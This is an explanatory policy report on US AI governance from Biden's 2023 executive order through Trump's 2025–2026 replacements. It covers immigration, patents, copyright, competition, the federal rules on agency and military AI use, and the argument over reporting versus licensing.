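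### The objection on behalf of American workers

Supporters of the visa provisions saw foreign experts as a source of growth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness* called attracting global talent vital to the economy. Critics replied that employers may claim a labor shortage when they simply do not want to pay more. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group with ties to labor unions, reported in 2020 that the Labor Department had certified 60 percent of H-1B jobs at wage levels below the local median for the occupation.

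This objection is weak against O-1A and EB-1 visas, since an employer cannot easily replace a leading researcher with a cheaper one. It is stronger against H-1B visas, which also cover ordinary programming jobs, and against adding occupations to Schedule A. The usual search for American candidates is slow and expensive, but it tests whether anyone is available. An occupation with a shortage one year may have many unemployed workers a few years later, and the list would still exempt employers from searching. Biden's order acknowledged the concern by telling the Labor Department to consult worker advocates as well as industry.

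### Tighter rules and the H-1B fee

The review that Trump began with Executive Order 14179 also covered Biden's immigration measures, as the American Immigration Lawyers Association pointed out in *Executive Order on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The biggest change came in decisions on individual petitions. Between the last quarter of the 2024 fiscal year and the same quarter of 2025, the denial rate rose from 25.6 to 46.6 percent for EB-1 extraordinary ability petitions and from 38.8 to 64.3 percent for national interest waivers. The National Foundation for American Policy attributes this to a crackdown by the agency's political leaders, because the administration had issued no new regulations for either category. Congress did not define "national interest", so officials can apply the term generously or strictly. Biden had used the same discretion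 to help applicants.

From January to March 2026, USCIS still denied 58 percent of the EB-1 extraordinary ability petitions it decided and 52 percent of the waiver requests, according to Immi-USA's *USCIS Approval Rates Q2 2026 Insights For EB-2 NIW, O-1, & EB-1A* (2026). It approved 91 percent of O-1 petitions, so leading experts could come to work temporarily but had much more trouble staying permanently. The administration has also suspended decisions inside the United States for citizens of 39 countries, including Iran and Nigeria.

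The H-1B denial rate stayed near 2 percent, possibly because a 2020 legal settlement limited officials' freedom to change the criteria. In September 2025, Trump instead barred new H-1B workers from entering for 12 months unless their employers paid $100,000, according to Alston & Bird's *Executive Order Tracker*. Trump said employers had abused the program to replace Americans with cheaper workers. USCIS later exempted many people already in the country, such as students changing to H-1B status.

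The fee has been in dispute ever since:

1. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against it in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026).
2. In July, an appeals court refused to revive it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).
3. Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through an ordinary regulation, with public comments due by September 24, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).
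4. In September, Trump renewed the original fee even though the courts had blocked it, and the administration added other restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners, as Anderson reported in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026).

A flat fee is an imprecise way to address the objection about low wages, because it is the same for a highly paid AI researcher as for a junior programmer. Start-ups and universities are also less able to pay it than large technology companies. The administration has separately proposed raising the minimum wages for H-1B workers, which would address underpayment more directly.

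### Computing power and money for research

University researchers often lack the computing power to study large AI models, let alone train them. Section 5.2 gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared collection of computing power, data, models and training materials. The foundation first had to find out what other agencies could contribute.

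The pilot opened on January 24, 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofit organizations as partners. Researchers could apply for time on government supercomputers or commercial cloud services. Nvidia offered computing and software worth $30 million, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. The foundation and the Energy Department chose the first 35 projects in May, and by October the pilot had supported more than 150 research teams.

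These contributions could support many studies of existing models, but they could not put universities on equal terms with AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The pilot also depended on voluntary contributions and had no permanent authorization from Congress. But Trump kept the pilot, and his July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" operation that could serve more researchers.

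The foundation also continued to fund National AI Research Institutes after the revocation. The two it had launched by October 2024 apply AI to astronomy. In July 2025, it announced $100 million for five institutes, including renewed funding for some existing ones.

The foundation also had to fund at least one regional research program that gave priority to AI. The White House cited as an example a North Carolina program on regenerative medicine, which develops ways to repair or replace tissue. AI was only one of the program's tools, so the foundation seems to have interpreted the instruction broadly.

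Section 5.2 assigned smaller tasks to other agencies:

- **Energy.** The Energy Department had to start a program to train 500 new researchers by 2025, report on how AI could improve the electric grid, and develop tools for building scientific AI models. It also had to set up an office to coordinate AI work across its 17 national laboratories.
- **Veterans.** The Department of Veterans Affairs had to hold two three-month competitions for AI that could improve veterans' health care. One challenge was to produce a doctor's notes from a recorded conversation with a patient.
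- **Health.** The Department of Health and Human Services had to give priority to grants for responsible AI, including work on better health data and tools that profile a patient's immune responses.

### Who is the inventor when AI helps?

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In 2020, the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused to accept an AI system called DABUS as the inventor on two applications. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, but did not decide what happens when a person invents something with AI's help. The order gave USPTO 120 days to explain to patent examiners and applicants how patent law treats such inventions.

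USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) came out on February 13, two weeks early. It allowed a patent if at least one person had made a "significant contribution" to every claim, meaning each numbered description of what the patent protects. USPTO took its test from a 1998 court case about which members of a team count as inventors. Each person had to:

1. contribute significantly to the conception of the invention, or in some unpredictable fields to the experiment that first made it work
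2. make a contribution that is not insignificant compared with the whole invention
3. do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors

Conception means forming a definite idea of the complete, working invention, so recognizing a problem or having a general goal is not enough. Someone who merely asked an AI system to solve a problem might not be an inventor, but someone who carefully designed a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be.

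The USPTO illustrated the test with Ruth and Morgan, two fictional business owners who want a transaxle (a part that combines the gears and axle) for a remote-control car. IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024) describes the scenarios.

| What happens | Result under the 2024 guidance |
|---|---|
| Ruth and Morgan ask an AI system for a design and try to patent its answer | Neither is an inventor |
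| Morgan builds that design exactly, from well-known materials | Morgan is still not an inventor |
| They ask for other designs, find that the one they choose needs changes, and experiment until it works | Both are inventors |
| They then ask the AI system to suggest an ordinary material for their improved version | Both are still inventors |
| Maverick, an engineer, oversaw the AI system's general training and knew nothing of their problem | Maverick is not an inventor |

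The builder of an AI system can sometimes be an inventor. USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer* gives a hypothetical example in which Raghu, an AI expert at a university, helps Marisa, a professor, search for a prostate cancer drug. In one version, Raghu runs an existing program on about 20,000 compounds and sorts the results. He is not an inventor, because this takes only ordinary skill and Marisa and a colleague then redesign the best compound. In the other version, he builds and trains a new model specifically to improve drugs of this kind, and he is a joint inventor of the compound it produces.

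IPKat warned that it could be very hard to distinguish a system built for a specific problem from one built for a more general problem, and expected disputes over who owns valuable results. Such disputes can be costly because each joint owner of a US patent can normally use or license it without the others' consent.

IPKat saw less of a problem with inventions for which no human qualifies as an inventor. It argued that any valuable invention would still require considerable human work, and that routine AI inventions would not deserve a patent anyway. The first point holds only while inventing with AI requires people to do much of the thinking.

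The USPTO also had 270 days to issue further guidance on AI. In July 2024, it updated its guidance on which AI inventions are eligible for patents, and it revisited the subject several times in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions*.

### The replacement guidance of 2025

On November 28, 2025, the USPTO withdrew the February 2024 guidance in full. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) attributes the change to Trump's Executive Order 14179 and calls the new approach "pro-patent, pro-AI".

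USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) rejects applying the 1998 test to one person working with AI, because the test compares the contributions of several people and an AI system is not a person. For a single inventor, examiners now ask only whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. They treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, even if it generates ideas. The 1998 test still applies when several people work together.

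The new guidance has tidier legal reasoning but gives less help with hard cases. Suppose Ruth reads the AI system's first design closely enough to describe every part of the transaxle. She had only a general goal when she typed the request, which suggests that she did not conceive the invention. Yet she now has the complete and definite idea that the test requires, and the guidance allows inventors to use ideas from others. USPTO included no new examples to settle the question.

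The difference will probably matter more in court than while USPTO reviews the application. Under both versions, USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. An examiner will rarely know how much of the work AI did, but a competitor accused of infringing the patent has good reason to find out. Judges can then apply their own reading of patent law, whatever USPTO has advised.

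### A copyright study that came too late

The order required USPTO to make copyright recommendations to the president after a study of AI that the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, had already begun. The recommendations had to cover the protection of works made with AI and the use of copyrighted works to train AI.

The Copyright Office published the study in parts. The first, in July 2024, covered digital imitations of people's voices and appearance. The second, on works made with AI, came out on January 29, 2025, nine days after Trump revoked the order. The 180 days USPTO had to issue the recommendations had therefore not started when the order ended.

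The second part concluded that existing law could handle AI output. Copyright protects only what a human has created. Someone who asks AI for a picture of a lighthouse does not own the copyright in it, because prompts alone do not give a person enough control over how current systems draw it. An illustrator who draws a lighthouse and has AI color it keeps the copyright in the parts of the drawing that remain visible. People can also protect their own creative changes to AI output, or an original arrangement of it.

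The Copyright Office was stricter about prompts than the USPTO had been in 2024. A patent can protect a solution that a skillful prompt helped to find, but copyright protects the particular words or images, which the AI system usually chooses.

The third part of the Copyright Office's report, on training, appeared in May 2025 as a "pre-publication" version. Training usually involves copying protected works, so a developer without permission has to rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. The Office concluded that whether training qualifies depends on the case. It considered training for research or analysis more likely to qualify. It said that copying vast numbers of works to produce commercial content that competes with them goes beyond the established limits of fair use, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally.

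The Copyright Office also argued that AI could harm authors by flooding the market with works similar to theirs, even if it did not closely copy any single work. It preferred to let voluntary licensing develop before the government intervened. Trump dismissed the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after this part of its report appeared, and she challenged her dismissal in court.

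### Control of chips, cloud services and data

Developing a large AI model takes advanced chips, cloud computing, data and skilled engineers. When Biden signed the order, Nvidia sold most of the chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google provided most of the cloud computing. The cloud companies were also developing AI, so a start-up could depend on a competitor for its computing power.

In Section 5.3, Biden told agencies working on AI policy to use their existing powers to promote competition. They were to address concentrated control of key inputs, stop unlawful collusion and prevent dominant companies from disadvantaging rivals. He could only encourage the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main enforcer in this area, to consider using its powers, including its power to make rules.

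In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. It used its power to study industries, which doesn't require accusing anyone of breaking the law. On January 17, 2025, three days before the executive order was revoked, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

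The FTC's staff found that the cloud companies had received shares of the developers' revenue or rights to part of their equity, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. For example, if a cloud company invests $5 billion on condition that the developer spends $3 billion on its services, the cloud company gets $3 billion back as sales, and other cloud providers cannot compete for that business.

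The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers. They could also make it costly for an AI developer to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack. The report drew on private contracts, but it did not find that any partnership was illegal. The FTC did not make a rule on competition in AI while the order was in force.

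The order offered smaller companies modest help. The Small Business Administration had to prioritize AI in some of its programs, including up to $2 million in prizes for organizations that train and advise start-ups. It also had to check whether its loan programs covered the cost of adopting AI. These measures could help a small company use AI or build a product on someone else's model, but not train a large model of its own.

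The order required the Commerce Department to help semiconductor start-ups get equipment, data and designs through programs funded by the CHIPS Act of 2022. One of these programs, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, had to offer flexible membership so that small companies could join. In August 2025, the department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the center.

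## What rules did the order lead to for the government's own AI, civilian and military?

Biden had more freedom to set rules for the government's own AI than for visas, patents or private companies. OMB wrote the rules for agencies' ordinary systems. Section 10.1(i) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, exempted AI used as a component of a "national security system", which Biden left to a separate memorandum.

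Whether OMB's rules applied depended on the system, not the agency using it. The rules did not cover national security systems, which the law defines as those that handle classified information or serve intelligence, military command, weapons and similar missions. Routine administration does not count, so the rules would cover a program that checks the Pentagon's payroll but not one that guides a missile. OMB also exempted the intelligence agencies from its main safeguards. It received 208 written comments on its draft, including objections to the defense and intelligence exemptions, and responded in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

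Unlike the order, OMB's rules bound independent regulatory agencies, because OMB relied on laws from 2020 and 2022 that define "agency" more broadly.

### Chief AI officers and inventories

OMB's main civilian rules, memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024, made each agency's chief AI officer responsible for coordinating its use of AI, promoting innovation and managing the risks. The largest agencies also needed a governance board of senior officials. Having the same officer promote AI and manage its risks kept that work in one place, but it also gave the person who decided on exceptions a reason to want more AI in use.

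Agencies also had to keep publishing inventories of how they used AI, a practice that began under Trump and that Congress had since written into law. Biden's OMB added questions about risk to the inventories. It also told agencies to publish the code of AI they had developed for their own use, including model weights, unless a law, a contract or an identifiable risk prevented it.

### Which uses needed safeguards

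Most government AI, such as a tool that sorts internal email, faced few new requirements. The strict rules applied to two categories, which OMB defined in M-24-10, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected a particular person's or organization's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to essential services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or valuable or sensitive assets.

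OMB added two lists of 14 kinds of activity that it presumed to qualify. They included controlling dams, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, and interpreting interviews without a human interpreter when an agency decision depended on them. The presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" one of these activities. That phrase is broader than "principal basis", because a tool can sway a decision without being the main reason for it. A chief AI officer could rebut the presumption, but had to do so personally, with a written risk assessment, and tell OMB within 30 days.

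Agencies had to apply nine minimum practices to both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and six more to rights-impacting AI. They had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the AI.

### A fraud detector under the 2024 rules

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants a model to flag fraudulent claims. It would go through the following steps:

1. The agency checks OMB's lists and finds that they include detecting fraud in government services. The model is presumptively rights-impacting, so all 15 practices apply.
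2. It writes an impact assessment. This compares the expected benefit with other ways of doing the job, describes who could suffer from mistakes, and judges whether the data suit the task. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency should not use the model.
3. It tests the model under realistic conditions. Of 10,000 test claims, 100 are fraudulent. The model flags 80 of those and 198 honest ones, so 71 percent of the people it flags are innocent. The agency decides that a caseworker must examine each flagged claim before any payment stops.
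4. It compares groups. A third of the honest claimants are over 60, but they account for 132 of the 198 false alarms. Their false alarm rate is 4 percent, against 1 percent for younger people. The agency has to address this gap, and must stop using the model for decisions if it cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.
5. Someone who did not help develop the model reviews the assessment and the test results. The agency also consults groups that represent claimants, since OMB accepted that consulting suspects about fraud detection would be impractical.
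6. Once the model is in use, the agency describes it in plain language in its inventory, trains the caseworkers, monitors the results and repeats the real-world test at least once a year.
7. If the model leads the agency to treat a claim as fraudulent, the agency notifies the claimant and, where practicable, offers an appeal to a human. It does not have to let claimants opt out, because OMB made an exception for fraud detection.

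An agency that could not adopt the required practices by December 1 could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. Its chief AI officer could also waive particular practices after finding in writing that they would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had to publish summaries of their waivers as far as the law allowed. Without an extension or waiver, an agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the model.

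### Buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI and often cannot see the data or code behind it. OMB's director addressed this problem in a purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). Agencies had to identify their contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by November 1, 2024, and bring them into line with the rules a month later.

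Young also wanted to prevent vendor lock-in. An agency whose records are in a format that only one company's software can read will find it hard to switch suppliers, even if a competitor offers a better model. The memorandum therefore required agencies to consider whether products from different suppliers could work together. It did not cover common products with minor AI features, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, or AI that a contractor chose to use in its own work.

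### The hiring drive

Agencies needed people to do this testing and contract work, and section 10.2 of the order called for a "national surge" in hiring. One method was pooled hiring, in which several agencies recruit from a single group of applicants whom experts have already assessed.

By April 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people for "AI and AI-enabling roles" and planned to hire over 500 more in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Here’s how the government’s AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024). Under OMB's definition, these roles can include lawyers, managers and contracting officials as well as engineers.

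The total eventually passed 200, but former officials told Bennett, for *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (2025), that most of these people were gone by April 2025. No exact number is available. Many were easy to dismiss because new federal employees serve a probationary period of up to three years, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) by Brookings, a Washington research institute. Brookings found that agencies advertised 318 technical jobs requiring AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. From the start of 2025 until its study in April 2026, they advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

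The Trump administration also wanted more technical staff. In December 2025, after the government had lost more than 300,000 jobs that year, the administration announced US Tech Force, a program to recruit 1,000 AI experts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025). The recruits serve for two years, which may attract people from industry, but agencies will need staff to look after their systems for longer than that.

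### What the 2025 replacements changed

On April 3, 2025, Trump's OMB replaced both of Biden's memoranda with M-25-21 and M-25-22. ML Strategies (2025), a law firm's consultancy, called them the administration's first binding, concrete AI policies. The White House quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, as blaming slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

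OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) kept much of Biden's structure. Agencies still needed chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories, and safeguards for risky uses, and they still had to stop using AI that did not comply. But the memo merged the two risk categories into one, called "high-impact AI", and loosened several rules.

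| | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practices | Nine, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Exempting a use on OMB's list | The chief AI officer decides personally and reports to OMB | An appropriate official notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
| Comparing results across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement, though agencies must assess effects on civil rights |
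| Telling people about a harmful decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not among the seven practices |
| Appeal to a human | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Choosing a human instead of AI | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in size and length and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

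For the claimant in the fraud example, the most important loss is the notice, because a claimant who doesn't receive one is unlikely to appeal. The new deadline also gave agencies another year to finish work that Biden's OMB had wanted done four months earlier.

The revised policies allowed waivers on almost the same grounds as Biden's OMB had, although the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists waivers among the main differences. The new preference for American-made AI was a clearer change. The revised policies kept the concern about vendor lock-in and the advice that suppliers should not train their commercial products on government data without permission.

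### What the inventories show

In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69 percent more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023. The totals include pilots, planned projects and some retired systems, but exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They also overstate the growth. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase from 2024 was about 50 percent.

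Agencies labeled 445 AI uses high-impact in 2025, compared with 351 labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting the year before. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the 445, including a tool that summarizes clinical data, according to Government Executive (2026). The share of all uses with these labels fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies kept 175 of the riskier ones in the new category and downgraded 32. The downgraded uses included nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department, including software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to examine first. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies also placed 110 uses in a new group for AI that was on OMB's list but that they had decided was not high-impact.

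Biden's definitions had also used the words "principal basis," but only the chief AI officer could exempt a listed use. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on Biden's policies, told FedScoop that the phrase makes little technical sense because risky AI usually informs a human decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. The agency in the fraud example could argue that its caseworker makes the decision and treats the model's output only as a suggestion. OMB tried to limit that argument by stating that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but agencies apply the test to their own AI.

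The bigger problem is that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required details about safeguards. The agencies may have tested these systems without reporting it, but the public cannot check. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, says that most descriptions are only one sentence long. Around the compliance deadline in April 2026, several agencies added details to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from some of their uses.

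### The National Security Memorandum

Section 4.8 of the order set a 270-day deadline for drafting the memorandum on military and intelligence AI. Biden signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024, about three months after the draft was due. The memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), covers much more than the government's own systems. Its three aims were to keep the United States ahead in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to build international agreement on how to govern AI.

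The first aim led to measures on chips, energy and espionage. Biden wanted more secure and varied supplies of chips. He told the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to consider large AI models when they planned new computing centers. White House staff had to coordinate faster permits for AI data centers and the power plants and transmission lines they need. Intelligence agencies had to identify weak points in the AI supply chain and give higher priority to foreign efforts to steal American AI technology. Officials who screen foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would reveal a company's training methods.

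The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute, then about a year old, the government's main contact for AI companies that wanted their models tested. Within 180 days, the institute had to try to test at least two leading models before their release, though companies could refuse. It would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they could carry out harmful actions on their own. The National Security Agency handled classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department handled nuclear and radiological ones.

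### Prohibited and high-impact military uses

A companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, did for these systems roughly what M-24-10 did for civilian ones. It went further by prohibiting some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer a person's religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone
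- make the final decision on someone's immigration status, including asylum
- estimate the civilian casualties of a planned strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader
- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Some of these are conditions more than bans. An agency could still use AI to estimate casualties if it had tested the system and if trained people supervised it.

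High-impact uses were legal but needed extra safeguards, such as risk assessments, realistic tests, trained operators and human oversight. These uses included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and helping to design dangerous chemical or biological materials. As on the civilian side, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards.

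### Too weak or too slow?

The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the policy left national security agencies to police themselves. This was a serious criticism, because if an AI system wrongly labels someone a terrorist, that person may never learn that the system exists. Agencies had to give the White House a list of their high-impact AI uses each year, but they did not have to publish it. The civilian rules at least produced public inventories that Brookings and journalists could analyze.

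People who wanted faster adoption worried that assessments and approvals would keep good tools from soldiers while rivals used theirs freely. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that clear rules would speed adoption, because officials tend to avoid new technology when they are unsure what is safe or legal. Either could be true, depending on the use. A short list of bans takes little time and settles many questions, but fully assessing every high-impact system takes staff that agencies often lack.

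Trump sided with the critics who wanted the government to move faster. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, he blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for dependence on single suppliers. The memorandum rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Biden's military rules had stayed in force for more than 16 months after Trump revoked the order.

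### The military rules after June 2026

Trump's memorandum has four themes: faster adoption, adapting commercial AI to military needs, assurance that systems work reliably, and accountability. It forbids AI that censors free speech, contains ideological bias or carries out unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders responsible for compliance. But it omits the framework's specific bans, including the one on nuclear weapons. It assigns defense and intelligence agencies to set testing methods, and it is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which houses the AI Safety Institute's successor.

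Its strongest new rule requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A military unit has good reason to want software that its maker cannot switch off during an operation. But the rule could also stop a developer from enforcing its own limits on military use, which would remove one of the few checks from outside the government.

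Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the priority has shifted decisively from governance to speed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) instead reads this memorandum and Trump's June order on AI security as a more cautious turn. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Klare is comparing with Trump's own hands-off start in 2025, while Small Wars Journal is comparing with Biden.

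How much protection remains depends on documents that Trump's memorandum required. By September 3, 2026, officials had to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems that matched the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", and the Defense Department had to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A classified annex was due the same day, so some of the rules that replace Biden's published list of bans may be secret.

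## Why did the order rely on reporting and guidance instead of licenses?

The order's strictest requirement for AI developers was to report their activities to the government. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model. Two senators and the head of OpenAI had publicly proposed requiring such permission in 2023, so Biden's staff chose reporting while licensing, a stronger measure, was under discussion.

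### How the White House wrote the order

Biden took a personal interest in AI. In April 2023, his staff showed him ChatGPT and fake videos of himself, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). Over the following months, his cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. Four days before the signing, he went through the text with aides in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70, according to *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023).

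Biden believed that the government had acted too late on social media, and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying that it could not move "at a normal government pace" on AI. The need for speed favored an executive order because Congress had only begun to debate AI.

Bruce Reed, who later chaired the White House AI Council, supported the work from the president's inner circle. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who studied cybersecurity and AI, was the special adviser on AI. He told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that Elizabeth Kelly, who went on to lead the AI Safety Institute, had been "a key partner" in the order. Labor and civil rights groups also pressed the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing, which helps explain why an order with such a long section on security also covers hiring and housing.

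Barack Obama advised the White House from outside government. He met AI company leaders, raised national security and discrimination with them, and discussed regulation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. These accounts come from aides to Obama and Biden, and they don't show that he changed any particular provision of the order.

### What companies had already promised

The order built on promises the White House had obtained from the industry. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of leading AI companies to the White House in May 2023, and seven companies announced voluntary commitments that July. By June 2024, 15 companies had made them. The companies agreed to have independent red teams test their systems before release for security threats and social harms such as bias, and to publish reports on what their systems could do.

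Buchanan said the companies had made these commitments to the public as well as to the president, and that anyone could use them to hold a company to its word. He noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had since published long reports on the testing of their major models. But a company that broke its commitments faced only embarrassment.

The order did not require companies to run safety tests, although Buchanan said it used the Defense Production Act to make sure they were "actually doing the safety tests". A company could have abandoned its promise to test and still obeyed the order by reporting that it had no results. The promise to test and the legal duty to report were useful mainly together.

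Buchanan also said that the order "doesn't limit what [companies] can develop" and that he did not want the government to be "unduly limiting the potential of AI". He often pointed out that private companies had invented modern AI, whereas the government had driven nuclear and space technology. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said that the administration had only begun to work out what the relationship between the government and these companies should be.

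### The license that others proposed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He recommended a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. He also suggested independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself.

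The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law that September, about seven weeks before Biden signed the order. Under their proposal, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. To keep a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

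Other industries already require licenses. Mark and Scher (2025) give the example of nuclear power in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study that favors licensing. A company needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. For AI, they consider requiring approval before a company trains a model, publishes its weights or offers it online.

Licensing puts the burden of persuasion on the developer instead of the government. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Under the order, the developer had to report the result but could release the model the next day unless officials persuaded it to wait. Under a licensing law, the developer could not release the model until it had convinced the regulator that the danger was under control.

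### Whether Biden had the legal power

The order does not explain why it contains no license, but Buchanan gave the main legal reason in 2024, saying that what the government can compel "is ultimately a congressional question". Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion. NIST can write standards but cannot enforce them. Mark and Scher think a generous reading of the Defense Production Act might allow a president to make cloud providers favor customers the government had vetted. But the Act's ban on hoarding covers scarce materials, and model weights are too easy to copy to count as scarce. A duty to report training does not by itself restrict a model's release.

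The Supreme Court had also made it riskier for agencies to base new powers on old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not push the electricity industry from coal toward other sources without clear authorization from Congress. The "major questions" doctrine requires such authorization when an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance, and licensing the AI industry would almost certainly qualify.

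Free speech was a less serious obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights, and to accept a licensing system with proper procedures. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so any licensing law would face lawsuits.

The lack of a statute therefore convincingly explains why Biden did not create a general license by executive order. It does not show that licensing was a bad idea or that he could not have asked Congress for it. The order also did not use export-control law, a stronger power Biden already had, which can restrict foreigners' access to a model. He applied it to the unpublished weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, in his last days in office.

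### Whether the government knew what to test

A regulator needs a standard for refusing a license, and in October 2023 the government had no agreed test for whether a model was too dangerous to release. That is why the order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. According to Buchanan, the AI Safety Institute was meant to publish guidance on testing, which the Commerce Department would then use as the basis for its questions to companies. Officials could learn from the answers before deciding on firmer rules.

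This was a good reason not to set a pass mark in 2023. Even the institute's draft of January 2025 left each developer to decide how much risk was acceptable. It was a weaker reason to reject every kind of license. Without a perfect test of a model's abilities, an inspector can still check whether the company has secured the weights, has run the tests it promised, and can shut the model down. Most of the conditions that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed could be checked in this way.

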